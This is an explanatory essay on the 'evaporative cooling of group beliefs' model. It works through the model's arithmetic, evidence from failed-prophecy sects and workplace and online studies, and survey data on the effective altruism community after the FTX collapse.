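# Evaporative cooling of group beliefs and its application to AI safety communities

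## Yudkowsky's 2007 argument and how it works

Evaporative cooling of group beliefs is the claim that a group's average view becomes more extreme when its less convinced members leave, even if no member changes their mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and errors in human reasoning, named the idea in a short blog essay in December 2007. His examples were cults, the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand and an internet mailing list. Readers have since applied it to two overlapping communities much closer to his own. One is effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good, and the other is people who work on AI safety. Some also see it in AI companies whose safety-minded staff have resigned.

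### The puzzle and the usual answer

When a cult names a date for the end of the world and the date passes, one would expect the members' faith to weaken. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, starts from the report that early researchers on cults often found the reverse. After a failed prophecy, or the discovery of some moral flaw in the founder, the group came back with more conviction than before. He mentions the Jehovah's Witnesses, who expected Armageddon in 1975, and the Unarians, who expected an intergalactic spacefleet on 27 September of that year. (Strictly, these two cases show only that a group can survive such a failure. Whether its members believed more afterwards is a further matter.)

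The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or of having acted against a belief, which people may relieve by believing more firmly. Someone who has given away all their property because they expected flying saucers to arrive cannot easily admit that they did it for nothing. They look for thoughts that ease the disappointment and end up more fanatical than before. On this account, the group becomes more fervent because each member does.

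Yudkowsky does not reject this explanation, but he suggests that another force may also be acting, one that does not require anyone's beliefs to change. He took the idea from an animation of a technique in atomic physics.

### The analogy

Physicists use evaporative cooling to bring a cloud of atoms close to absolute zero. They hold the atoms in a trap with an energy barrier set a little above the atoms' average energy. Now and then, a collision gives one atom enough energy to escape. That atom takes far more than the average energy with it, so the average energy of the remaining atoms drops. If this goes on long enough, the cloud can become a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of matter in which the atoms behave as a single quantum object.

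Yudkowsky applies this process to groups whose members differ in how strongly they believe, where a shock drives some of them to leave. His example comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, the 1956 study of a flying-saucer group by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, in which one member left as soon as the saucer failed to land. Later archival work has put the study's reliability in doubt. Yudkowsky suggests that the first to leave is likely to be a relatively sceptical member who had been restraining the others, rather than an average one. Once the sceptics have gone, the remaining discussion is between extreme fanatics and slightly less extreme ones, and the group's middle position lies somewhere between theirs.

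The argument depends on the claim that doubters leave first, which Yudkowsky supports with a rhetorical question. The claim is a plausible guess about what happens after a prophecy fails, but it is less obviously right when a founder is disgraced, because the most devoted followers may also feel the most betrayed.

In the trap, the hottest atoms escape and leave the rest colder on average, whereas in a cult the lukewarm members leave and the remaining group is more fervent. Calorion, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, therefore proposed calling the effect "evaporative heating". This reversal doesn't harm the argument, which takes from physics only the fact that a collection's average changes when the things that leave differ systematically from those that stay. When a reader asked whether the cultists' brains would "freeze", Yudkowsky discouraged extending the comparison, replying that only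 "mathematically precise metaphors" have that kind of power.

### The arithmetic of leaving

Yudkowsky's essay makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is about a composition effect, a change in a group's average that comes only from a change in its membership. The second is that the people who remain then talk one another into stronger views. The composition effect is arithmetic and can be written down exactly.

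Give every member a number for how strongly they hold the group's distinctive belief. Suppose a fraction *f* of the members leaves. The old mean is a weighted average of the leavers' mean and the stayers' mean, with weights *f* and 1 − *f*. Solving for the stayers' mean and subtracting the old one gives

shift in mean = *f*/(1 − *f*) × (old mean − leavers' mean).

This is an identity, so it holds for any group and any scale without psychological assumptions. The shift depends on what share of the members leave and how far they stood from the average. The multiplier *f*/(1 − *f*) grows quickly with that share, from about 0.11 when a tenth of the members leave to 1 when half leave and 4 when four-fifths leave. If one member in a hundred leaves, their departure cannot shift the average by even a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale, however lukewarm they were. So if a large group becomes visibly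 more fervent after a handful of resignations, something other than this arithmetic must explain the change.

In a group of ten members whose conviction runs from 1 to 10, the mean is 5.5. If members 1, 2 and 3 leave, then *f* is 0.3 and the leavers' mean is 2, so the mean rises by 0.3/0.7 × 3.5 = 1.5, to 7, although nobody has become more convinced. There are still three members at 8 or above, but they are now three in seven rather than three in ten, which gives them a larger share of whatever the group controls, such as its name, money or mailing list.

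One exit can also set off another. Suppose members will tolerate a group somewhat more zealous than they are, but leave if they are more than 2.5 points below the current mean.

| Members present | Mean | Who leaves next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 to 10 | 6.5 | 3 |
| 4 to 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 to 10 | 7.5 | nobody |

Member 4 starts 1.5 points below the mean, within the limit. Two rounds later, with the same views, member 4 is 3 points below the mean and leaves. The departures then stop because member 5 is exactly 2.5 points below the new mean, which is within the limit. Each departure raises the group's average but also narrows its range of views, so eventually everyone left is close enough to the mean to stay. How many people leave depends on how much distance they will tolerate. With a limit of 1.5 instead of 2.5, departures continue until only members 7 to 10 remain,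 with a mean of 8.5. With a limit of 4.5, nobody leaves.

All of this assumes that the less convinced members leave. If members 9 and 10 leave instead, perhaps because the group has grown too timid for them, the leavers' mean is 9.5, the shift is 0.2/0.8 × (5.5 − 9.5) = −1, and the mean falls to 4.5, so the group becomes more moderate. If people leave whenever they are more than 2.5 points from the mean, members 1, 2, 9 and 10 all go and the mean stays at 5.5. The group is then more uniform but no more extreme. So however many people leave, one cannot tell which way a group is heading without knowing where the leavers stood relative to the rest. One also needs to know who is joining, since a steady supply of lukewarm recruits can cancel the effect of lukewarm departures.

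### What the stayers do to one another

A composition effect can move a group's average only as far as its most extreme member's view, so the mean in the group of ten cannot pass 10 however many moderates leave. If the average ends up beyond any member's original view, some members must have become more extreme. Yudkowsky allows for this too, writing that once a group has lost its voices of moderation, the people who remain may encourage one another and suppress dissent until they become more fanatical. He links this to what he calls an affective death spiral, in which enthusiasm for an idea feeds on itself.

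Psychologists had studied something close to this for decades under the name group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to hold more extreme views after talking with one another. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein 1999), which brought that research to lawyers and political theorists, describes two main mechanisms. The first is a limited pool of arguments. In a group that already leans one way, most of the arguments members can offer lean that way too, so each member hears new arguments for that side. The second is social comparison. People like to hold a certain position relative to their peers, such as a little bolder than average, and they adjust their views to keep it when they learn where their peers stand. Learning the others' positions without any discussion produced about half as large a shift towards risk as discussion did.

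Departures would strengthen both mechanisms. When a moderate leaves, the group loses their arguments, and the average view against which the remaining members measure themselves becomes more extreme. There is also some evidence that opposing views limit polarization. Sunstein cites an experiment with six-member groups, each made up of two trios committed to opposite extremes. Discussion moved these groups towards the centre. They moved most on obscure matters of fact, such as the population of the United States in 1900, and least on highly visible public questions such as capital punishment, where people had presumably heard most of the arguments already. This suggests that a member who has spent years on a question may not be much affected by the loss of a colleague whose objections they already know.

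Sunstein also connected polarization with departures in 1999, eight years before Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that polarization can be "fortified through 'exit'", as members leave because they dislike where the group is going. *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 2019) describes both halves of the process. If only the strongest loyalists stay, the median member is more extreme, and the discussions that follow push the group further in the same direction. Sunstein adds a third mechanism, corroboration. People who are unsure of themselves tend to hedge, and agreement from others removes their reason for hedging. Someone who puts the likelihood of climate change at seven out of ten may go to nine after learning that most of the group believes it is happening.

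The two processes can add up. Suppose members 1, 2 and 3 leave the group of ten, and over the following months everyone else moves up one point except member 10, who is already at the top of the scale. The mean is now about 7.9. Of the total rise of 2.4 points, 1.5 came from the exit and roughly 0.9 from persuasion. An observer could not separate the two effects using only the averages before and after, but could do so by comparing each of the seven remaining members' later views with their earlier ones.

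The same comparison would help to test cognitive dissonance, but it would not fully distinguish dissonance from persuasion, because both predict that individual stayers become more convinced. Dissonance should affect even a believer who is alone or in a group that nobody has left, and it should be strongest in people who have made sacrifices they cannot undo. Persuasion requires a one-sided conversation. In a cult after a failure, all of these may be present, and the people who gave up their houses may also have the least to go back to, so sacrifice would predict both who stays and who becomes more convinced. Patri Friedman, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, guessed that evaporative cooling was real but had a smaller effect than dissonance. The essay contains no measurements that could test his guess.

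### The essay's cases and its advice

The essay also discusses two cases from outside religion, one of which is the Objectivist movement. When members learned of Ayn Rand's long affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden, a substantial fraction of them followed Branden out and took up a looser version of her philosophy. Yudkowsky suggests that those who stayed were the ones who really believed in her, along with some undecided people who from then on heard only one side. This, he says, may be why the Ayn Rand Institute was reportedly more fanatical than the original circle. A commenter named Adirian, who considered himself an Objectivist, thought this misdescribed the split. He said it produced two groups that defined Objectivism differently, one as a complete set of values and the other as a way of thinking. If he is right, a single scale of conviction doesn't fit this case, since those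 who left may have been just as convinced of something slightly different.

The other case is a transhumanist mailing list that Yudkowsky had belonged to. A small faction of "social democratic transhumanists" insulted every libertarian on it. Most of the libertarians left, most of the remainder stopped posting, and the list moved substantially to the left. No prophecy failed here, and there is no suggestion that the libertarians were lukewarm about transhumanism. They were at one end of a political scale, and the list moved towards the other. The case also shows that the effect can appear without people formally leaving, because only the opinions of members who post count on a mailing list.

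Yudkowsky doubted that the faction had planned this, but Roland, a commenter who had belonged to several churches, wrote that some leaders want this outcome and will do whatever they can to eject dissenters. In *Radicalisation* (2023), the economists Carvalho and Sacks formally model the deliberate version, in which an organisation screens out moderates and recruits only radicals. The organisation shrinks at first, but the purge puts it on a path to becoming both larger and more extreme, which could not happen through exits alone.

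Yudkowsky concludes from these cases that a group should be biased in favour of tolerating dissent, and should wait until well after an expulsion seems justified before carrying it out. His reasoning follows the chain in the table above, with expulsion in place of resignation. Removing the current outliers shifts the group's position, so somebody who used to look ordinary becomes the new oddball and the next candidate for removal.

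In a footnote, Yudkowsky accepts that any online discussion has to exclude spam and ordinary trolls, and that a technical list may also have to exclude kind but uninformed people. But he is wary of ejecting "articulate trolls". He argues that when a forum has one famous troll who disagrees with everything, someone with a milder, more reasonable objection does not stand out. He adds that there should not be so many of these trolls that they dominate, and admits that this theory may not have served him well in practice.

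Commenters were divided about it. Psy-Kosh expected a single habitual contrarian to have the opposite effect, because nobody would want to resemble that person, and thought several dissenters would be safer than one. Stuart Armstrong gave the example of the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, the official whose job was to argue against proposed saints. Quoting Wikipedia, he noted that John Paul II abolished the office in 1983 and canonised nearly 500 people, compared with 98 for all his twentieth-century predecessors. Abolishing the office may not have caused the increase, since a pope who wanted more saints would have had reason to do both.

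Yudkowsky also qualifies his advice with an idea from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn held that a young science tries hard to stay comprehensible to outsiders, and that it makes real technical progress only once it stops trying and lets its practitioners assume a large body of shared knowledge. Yudkowsky saw "a core of truth" in this, which implies that a field sometimes has to exclude people to get work done. A commenter, denis_bider, pointed out that excluding dissenters speeds a group up, which is good if it is the right group and bad if it is making progress towards the wrong things. I do not think the essay resolves this difficulty, and it is hard to see how any rule about expulsion could, because the members would already have to know whether their shared assumptions were sound.

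### Forerunners

Yudkowsky wrote in another footnote that he could not recall seeing the analogy elsewhere, but that someone might have noticed it before him. Several people had already made similar observations.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving a failing organisation "exit" and staying to object "voice". Loyalty keeps some members inside and objecting when they could leave. Hirschman saw that exit can weaken voice. If dissatisfied parents move their children to private schools, for example, the officials who run the public ones may hear fewer complaints. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's point about losing the members who moderated the group, though Hirschman was studying whether organisations recover from decline, not what causes fanaticism. The political theorist Brian Barry objected in 1974 that exit and voice are separate decisions,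 since a person can resign and complain at the same time and may remain a critic after leaving.

Russell Hardin, a political scientist at New York University, seems to have described the mechanism before Yudkowsky did. In 2011 a commenter on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts Yudkowsky's essay, credited Hardin with it, but described the source only as a book arguing that rational choice theory explains much apparently irrational behaviour. The source is most likely *The Crippled Epistemology of Extremism* (Hardin, 2002), a chapter in *Political Extremism and Rationality*, edited by Breton, Galeotti and colleagues. The volume's contributors all treat extremism as rational. This identification is not quite certain, because Hardin's earlier book *One for All* (1995) also pushes rational choice theory as far as it will go in explaining group conflict. A reader's 2009 summary, *A fanatic is a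 person who cannot change their mind*, reports the chapter's argument in Hirschman's terms. People who always lose in ordinary politics may exit and find a like-minded group. Over time, those with weaker commitment tend to leave that group too, which intensifies its beliefs. As the group grows more isolated, its members come to suspect the worst of outsiders.

The physical analogy may also have a precedent. According to PhilGoetz, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, the Swedish futurist Anders Sandberg used the same physics in the 1990s to explain why modern Swedes are so mild-mannered despite their Viking ancestors. In his account, the extremists sailed away and the milder people stayed home. This corresponds to the case of members 9 and 10, in which the analogy matches the physics.

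## Evidence that departures make groups more extreme

### The flying-saucer group

*When Prophecy Fails*, by the psychologists Festinger, Riecken and Schachter, is the best-known report of a group growing more fervent after a failed prophecy, and the one Yudkowsky drew on. The psychologists and several paid observers posed as believers to join the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. Martin expected a flood to devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers to rescue her followers before it began. When neither arrived, she announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had turned most reporters away now contacted the press to share this "Christmas message". The psychologists concluded that committed believers who support one another respond to disproof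 by keeping their belief and seeking converts.

Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar with a doctorate in political science, disputes almost all of this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025). He drew on a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers and on UFO magazines from the 1950s. The psychologists' argument depends on the group having done little recruiting before its prophecy failed, but Kelly found that Martin's followers had been recruiting for months. In September, *Roundhouse* magazine printed an August letter about the flood from Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's two most important followers, and it printed a sequel in October. *When Prophecy Fails* reports that no publication printed the letter. On 18 December, three days before the flood was due, Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing". Kelly also compares two visits to Martin's house. A salesman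 of cemetery plots who called in early December heard over an hour of explanation, and an air force sergeant who came on 18 December heard an hour and a half. The book treats the first visit as part of a quiet period and the second as energetic recruiting.

The aftermath also differs from the published story. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruitment and wrote that nobody wanted to lead. The group soon dispersed. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and Laughead suggested that their spirits might have been lifted instead. Martin continued to channel messages for decades under the name Sister Thedra, but the 24 volumes of her teachings that later followers compiled contain no defence of the prophecy or the Christmas message.

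The archive also shows how much the researchers influenced the group they were observing. Martin's followers called Riecken "Brother Henry" and treated him as a spiritual authority. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked for help with his own doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up just about everything, adding, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". This is a clear statement of cognitive dissonance, but a psychologist had prompted it. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone, and Martin cheered up and wrote the Christmas message. Another observer, Liz Williams, invented a prophetic dream about a flood and faked messages from space for a member she disliked.

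For evaporative cooling, the number of researchers in the group matters as much as their conduct. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the membership. So about a third of the group would have stayed because it was their job, no matter how anyone's beliefs changed.

Kelly probably overstates parts of his case. He writes that the misrepresentations were intentional, but the researchers' notes show that they meddled, not that they disbelieved their own conclusions. He also says that Martin recanted, which is a strong word for what she told the magazine. Her remark and Laughead's both look like attempts to reinterpret the prediction, much as dissonance theory would predict. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruitment was narrow and that the leaders' commitment to UFOs had deepened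 despite the failed prophecy. The Laugheads did wait for another saucer in May 1955, though a different psychic had predicted that one. Kelly answers that only continued belief in Martin's own prophecy should count, since she and the Laugheads had believed in aliens before they met.

This dispute is about individuals, whereas evaporative cooling is a claim about groups. Nobody disputes that the group fell apart, and after that it had no average belief that could rise. A sceptical reader of the book at Discover also noted that the group broke up within a few weeks and that most members probably stopped believing within days.

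The book contains some evidence about who left first. Of the 33 people who attended meetings at the Laugheads' home in Michigan, the psychologists judged eight to be heavily committed and seven somewhat doubtful, and said that the other eighteen could hardly be called members. A new follower whom they called Manya went out for a drink with her boyfriend after the first saucer failed to appear, and never came back. This fits Yudkowsky's guess that the loosely attached go first, although a newcomer can hardly have been restraining the others. But Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983) point out in *When The Bombs Drop* that the people most likely to defect were those who had faced the failure alone, so where somebody spent that night may have mattered as much as how sceptical they had been before it.

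Festinger confused the record further in 1957 by describing the same group as 25 to 30 people who "believed completely". If that were true, the group would have had no moderates to lose.

### Other prophecies that failed

In 1962, Hardyck and Braden published the first attempt to replicate the study. They investigated a Pentecostal group, the Church of the True Word, whose members went into fallout shelters to await a nuclear attack. Of the 135 people who went in, 103 stayed for 42 days, until their prophet told them to come out. They made no effort to win converts afterwards, despite many opportunities. According to Kelly, Hardyck and Braden found neither recruitment nor lasting conviction. According to Balch and colleagues, however, members remained firm in their beliefs and said that God had been testing their faith, so only the prediction about recruitment failed.

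Nearly a quarter of the group, 32 people, left the shelters early. If their average conviction had been three points below the group's on a ten-point scale, their departure would have raised the group's average by about 0.9 points without anyone becoming more convinced. Hardyck and Braden interviewed members only after the event, so their results cannot show whether this composition effect occurred.

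Balch and colleagues joined the activities of a small sect in Missoula, Montana, about a month before its prophecy failed. The sect called itself Baha'i, though the Baha'i Faith disowned it. Its leader, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, had predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980, and roughly 150 people in four states planned to take shelter. The researchers waited with believers in three of the shelters and interviewed 41 of Jensen's followers over the next six months.

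About 80 people came to a shared meal on the eve of the predicted war. Only 36 came to the next one, on 16 May, and almost all of them had been extremely active members. By late September, attendance was down to 11. The active group had shrunk to its core, much as Yudkowsky would expect. If the 44 people absent on 16 May had been two points below the earlier average, the average among the 36 who still came should have risen by about 2.4 points.

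Instead, the core was demoralised. Jensen brought a box of his books to the May meeting and urged everyone to distribute them, but nobody took any. Hardly anyone taught the faith that summer, and many members admitted to occasional doubts. The stayers' loss of conviction evidently outweighed whatever the sect gained from losing its less committed members.

Some people who stayed away from meals still believed. In Missoula, the researchers found only four believers who had rejected Jensen's claims after six months, and three had been central figures. Outside Montana, most believers gave up, including the entire Arkansas group. Four people are too few to support a general rule, but they show that the first people to renounce a belief are not always those who held it loosely.

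In the same study, some members who had presented themselves as true believers before 29 April later insisted that they had always been sceptical. A researcher who arrived after the failure and asked the leavers how strongly they had once believed would have heard many such answers. The results would then look like evaporative cooling whether or not it had occurred.

In a broader review, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2023) finds that the most common result of a failed prophecy in the published cases is the end of the group. He argues that this literature also suffers from survivorship bias, because surviving groups are easier to find and study than vanished ones. Groups that base their predictions on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible do better than those that rely on a leader's private revelations. Kelly also rechecked the five cases of survival in an influential 1985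 review by J. Gordon Melton. Two of the groups had disintegrated immediately, one had lost many of its members, and he could not verify what became of another.

This casts doubt on the pattern Yudkowsky set out to explain. Groups do not seem to come back stronger often enough to need a special theory, and those that do are the most likely to attract attention. The arithmetic of evaporative cooling still holds, but the Missoula case suggests that a failed prophecy is a poor place to look for the effect, because an event damaging enough to drive out the doubters will often weaken the faith of those who remain.

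### The Jehovah's Witnesses and the Objectivists

The Jehovah's Witnesses survived the failure of their 1975 prediction. By their own counts, active membership fell by about one percent in 1977 and again in 1978, then began growing again. A dip that small could not have changed the group's average fervour much. Kelly cites two studies of how the Witnesses reacted to failed dates, Zygmunt (1970) on several predictions and Singelenberg (1989) on Dutch Witnesses after 1975. Both found that the failures had harmed recruitment. Singelenberg's title quotes the phrase "It separated the wheat from the chaff", a member's version of the evaporative account in which departures purify the group. But the religion expects its members to preach, so weaker recruitment does not suggest that those who stayed became more fervent.

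The Objectivist example conflates two quarrels. Ayn Rand broke with Nathaniel Branden in 1968 and denounced him in her magazine without mentioning their affair, which became widely known only with Barbara Branden's biography in 1986. The "open system" of Objectivism came from the philosopher David Kelley, who argued in 1989 that Objectivists should be willing to engage with people who disagreed with them, and that Rand's philosophy was open to revision. Leonard Peikoff, Rand's heir, replied that it was closed. Kelley and his supporters then left the circle around the Ayn Rand Institute and founded their own organisation.

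The 1989 quarrel fits Yudkowsky's argument better than the earlier one he describes, because the person who left had been arguing for tolerance. But it involved no scandal to shock the group, only a disagreement about how to treat dissent. There are no measurements from either episode of what the people who stayed believed before and after.

### Who leaves an organisation

Research on workplaces has better data about who leaves. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that the members of an organisation grow alike through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places that seem to suit them, employers choose applicants who resemble the existing staff, and employees who turn out not to fit leave. In 1998, Schneider and three colleagues tested the overall prediction with personality questionnaires from nearly 13,000 managers in 142 American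 organisations, and found that managers in the same organisation tended to have similar personalities. This supports the theory as a whole but is weak evidence about attrition, because hiring alone could produce the same similarity.

In *Some Differences Make a Difference* (1991), Susan Jackson and colleagues followed the top management teams of 93 bank holding companies for four years. Managers who differed more from their teammates in characteristics such as age, education and career experience were more likely to leave, and more varied teams had higher turnover. O'Reilly, Chatman and Caldwell (1991) studied values, which are closer to beliefs. They found that newly hired accountants whose values matched their firm's poorly were more likely to have left two years later.

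So misfits tend to leave, but evaporative cooling also requires most of them to be moderates. That is plausible in a movement whose distinctive belief is demanding, since a lukewarm member has to make sacrifices to belong but gets little of the satisfaction. The bank studies cannot test whether most leavers are moderates, because they looked at differences in age and education, which do not measure zeal.

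### Whether the people who remain persuade one another

In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie ran an experiment in two Colorado cities that separates the effect of persuasion from that of departures. They recruited about sixty residents, choosing liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs, and divided them into ten groups. Participants privately recorded their opinions before and after their group discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) reports that the Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and that disagreement within the groups shrank.

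Since nobody joined or left during the discussions, the shifts must have come from individuals changing their minds. Participants also gave their answers privately, which makes it less likely that they were going along with the group in public. The experiment had no politically mixed groups for comparison, so it cannot show how much a few moderates would have slowed the shifts. It also measured opinions right after a short discussion, whereas members of a movement may talk to one another for years.

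Some of this polarization may be reasonable. Suppose four people begin with a neutral view of 0, and each independently finds evidence pointing to 6. If each gives the evidence the same weight as the starting point, each estimates 3. If they then share their evidence, they have four pieces to weigh against one starting point, so their combined estimate should be (4 × 6)/5 = 4.8. Without anyone making a mistake, the group reaches a more extreme view than any member held before.

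Now suppose all four had read the same article. They share only one piece of evidence and should stay at 3, but if they treat each other's agreement as independent confirmation, they will still move to 4.8. Mistakes like this probably account for some of the polarization in real groups, which can occur even when members exchange very little information. Departures can lead to a related mistake. After the dissenters leave, the remaining members will find that everyone around them agrees, and they may forget that this is partly because the dissenters left.

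### Following the same people online

Online communities keep records of what each member wrote before and after a disruption, so researchers can tell whether a group changed because its membership changed or because individual members did. In *The Great Ban* (2024), Lorenzo Cima and colleagues studied users affected when the discussion site Reddit closed many communities in 2020. They analysed 16 million comments by about 17,000 of these users over 14 months. Of the users studied, 15.6 per cent left Reddit. Those who stayed became 6.6 per cent less toxic on average, but this average hides the roughly 5 per cent of users whose toxicity rose by more than 70 per cent.

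The users in that study who stayed on Reddit had lost their like-minded communities and had to post elsewhere on the site. In evaporative cooling, by contrast, committed people stay together and lose everyone else. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, examines a closer case, in which two communities moved from Reddit to their own websites. One was made up of Donald Trump's supporters and the other of "incels" (men who define themselves by their lack of sexual relationships). After the move, both had fewer active users and fewer newcomers, and the Trump supporters showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation.

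One would expect that pattern if the casual members had not bothered to follow. But the new sites also had looser rules, and a ban gives people a grievance that an ordinary resignation does not, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Toxicity is also an imperfect measure of conviction, since people can be polite about extreme views or abusive about common ones.

### When the effect should appear

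For departures to make a group more extreme, the people who leave must already have been less convinced than those who stay, which researchers can establish only by asking them before they go. Those who stay must also keep most of their conviction through whatever drove the others out, and the remaining members of the Missoula sect did not. Gradual resignations should therefore produce a clearer effect than a public humiliation, because they give the remaining members less reason to doubt.

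Who joins a group matters as much as who leaves. Enthusiastic recruits can add to the effect of lukewarm members leaving, and lukewarm recruits can undo it. When Balch and colleagues returned to the Missoula sect in 1982, teaching had gradually resumed, and the new members were generally far more enthusiastic about it than those who had joined before the failed prophecy. Someone who compared only the summer of 1980 with 1982 might have attributed the revival to the departures, when it owed much to the newcomers.

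The further claim, that those who stay then talk one another into stronger views, depends on the moderates having had some influence before they left. The eighteen people in Michigan who were barely members would have lowered the group's average strength of belief, but they probably restrained nobody. A single respected sceptic might have changed many conversations, and losing that person could affect the group greatly even if the average barely moved.

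## The effective altruism and AI safety communities

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the largest funders of effective altruism (EA), and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Within weeks the movement was also criticised in the press over Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that one of its organisations had bought as a conference centre for about £15 million. That December, a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, applied Yudkowsky's idea to both events. The post, *EA is probably undergoing “Evaporative Cooling” right now*, predicted that the people who held EA's beliefs least strongly would leave, and warned that those who stayed might be less able to notice weaknesses in their beliefs or change course.

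Its author was unsure what to do about this, but suggested that people who recruit for EA, often at universities, should aim for moderately engaged members rather than highly engaged ones, to offset the loss of lukewarm members. Some commenters liked the idea for other reasons, such as the wider range of experience that less involved people would bring. One pointed out, however, that willingness to criticise is not the same as level of engagement. Another thought the movement had no shortage of criticism, because the forum had carried little else since FTX fell. Someone replied that the main organisations showed few signs of acting on any of it.

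The most important objection came from a commenter who expected many people to leave because they held EA's beliefs strongly. These people would care deeply about transparency, or about basing decisions on evidence, and would think EA's leading organisations had failed by those standards. Only people who left to avoid the bad publicity seemed to the commenter to fit the evaporative account.

If the commenter is right, the model predicts the reverse of what the post feared, at least for commitment to EA's principles. But trust in EA's institutions should be measured separately. If 20 of 100 members leave, and they are unusually principled and unusually distrustful, the remaining 80 would on average be less committed to EA's principles and more trusting of its institutions than the original group.

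| | Commitment to EA's principles | Trust in EA's institutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 members | 7 | 6 |
| The 20 leavers | 9 | 2 |
| The 80 stayers | 6.5 | 7 |

The remaining group is less devoted to the principles and trusts its leaders more. It would probably be worse at correcting its mistakes, as the post predicted, but recruiting moderates would not replace the committed critics it had lost. Another commenter already saw something like this on the forum, where some people professed loyalty to the community rather than to its ideals.

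One reader doubted that the model applied at all, because its only empirical support seemed to be three anecdotes in Yudkowsky's essay. The same person's post *Be less trusting of intuitive arguments about social phenomena* puts evaporative cooling first in a list of models that EAs and rationalists (the community that grew up around LessWrong and overlaps with EA) believe too readily. The post's main comparison is with the minimum wage. Economists long agreed that a minimum wage raises unemployment, based on a successful theory and statistical associations, but better studies of cause and effect overturned that consensus. Evaporative cooling has far less support than that theory had, so it deserves much less confidence.

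A more relevant example in the post is the argument that immigration raises crime in rich countries because the people most willing to leave home have weak social ties and poor job prospects. The post says evidence has refuted this argument, which has the same structure as evaporative cooling, since it predicts what happens to a group from a guess about who leaves. Commenters complained that several of the examples had never been intuitive, and that the evaporative cooling post had only said "probably". Still, the criticism of the guess is sound. It doesn't affect the arithmetic of evaporative cooling, but applying the idea to EA requires evidence about who leaves.

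### What the surveys show

The best available evidence comes from *FTX Community Response Survey Results* by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that regularly surveys the movement. In December 2022, 1,312 people answered questions about the crisis, including 1,012 of the 3,567 people who completed that year's main survey. Their doubts were mostly about institutions, as the commenter had supposed. Some 58 per cent said the crisis had given them concerns about EA's central organisations and 48 per cent about the leaders of those organisations, but only 25 per cent had concerns about EA's principles.

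The most engaged respondents were more worried than others about the organisations and their leaders, and less worried about the principles. If worry about institutions makes people leave, the departures should not have come mainly from less engaged members. But a highly engaged member may have a job and most of their friends in the movement, so the same worry might lead them to stay and complain, and lead a casual member to stop reading the forum.

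Respondents who prioritised longtermist causes, which aim to protect the far future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, reported fewer concerns and tended to trust the main organisations more. Respondents who favoured global poverty and mental health were more concerned, and more of them said they had become less likely to associate with EA publicly. If the more concerned people had left at a higher rate, EA would have shifted towards longtermism even if nobody had changed their mind.

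A year later Rethink Priorities' *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* reported a smaller survey of 398 people. Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 6.77, down from 6.99 shortly after the collapse, and trust in two of the three main organisations had fallen slightly. About 46 per cent wanted the community to change more than it already had because of FTX, against 26 per cent who did not, so the critics had not all left. If many distrustful members had left, that alone should have raised average satisfaction and trust among those who remained. As in the Missoula sect, the remaining members' own disappointment outweighed any such effect.

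Rethink Priorities could match some respondents across the two surveys. Satisfaction among these matched people fell by 0.41 points, compared with 0.22 for the whole sample. Dissatisfied members dropping out could produce this gap by keeping the overall average higher than it would otherwise be. But the gap is too small to rely on, because the uncertainty range for the 0.41-point fall runs from almost zero to 0.86, and the matched people were more satisfied than the rest to begin with.

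All these figures leave out people who have left the community completely, which could make satisfaction look higher than it was. If a tenth of the members had left with an average satisfaction of 4, their absence would have raised the average by about a third of a point, enough to hide a good part of the decline among everyone else. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this problem but notes that angry people may also be keener to answer. Among those who did answer, 39 per cent had become less engaged over the year and 29 per cent more engaged, but only about 4 per cent had stopped working on EA projects. By then, fewer than one per cent of those who explained their dissatisfaction called Wytham Abbey, one of the two shocks in the 2022 post, a very important reason, compared with 13 per cent for FTX.

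Cause priorities after FTX moved in the direction that selective departures would predict. According to *EA Survey 2024*, AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes whose average priority has risen since 2022. But both had been rising since the survey first included them, years before FTX, so the averages alone do not show that FTX caused the increase. Animal welfare is also not a longtermist cause. The earlier rise did not depend on people leaving. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 42 per cent of respondents had stayed in the community but changed their main cause since joining, and over half of those had moved away from global poverty.

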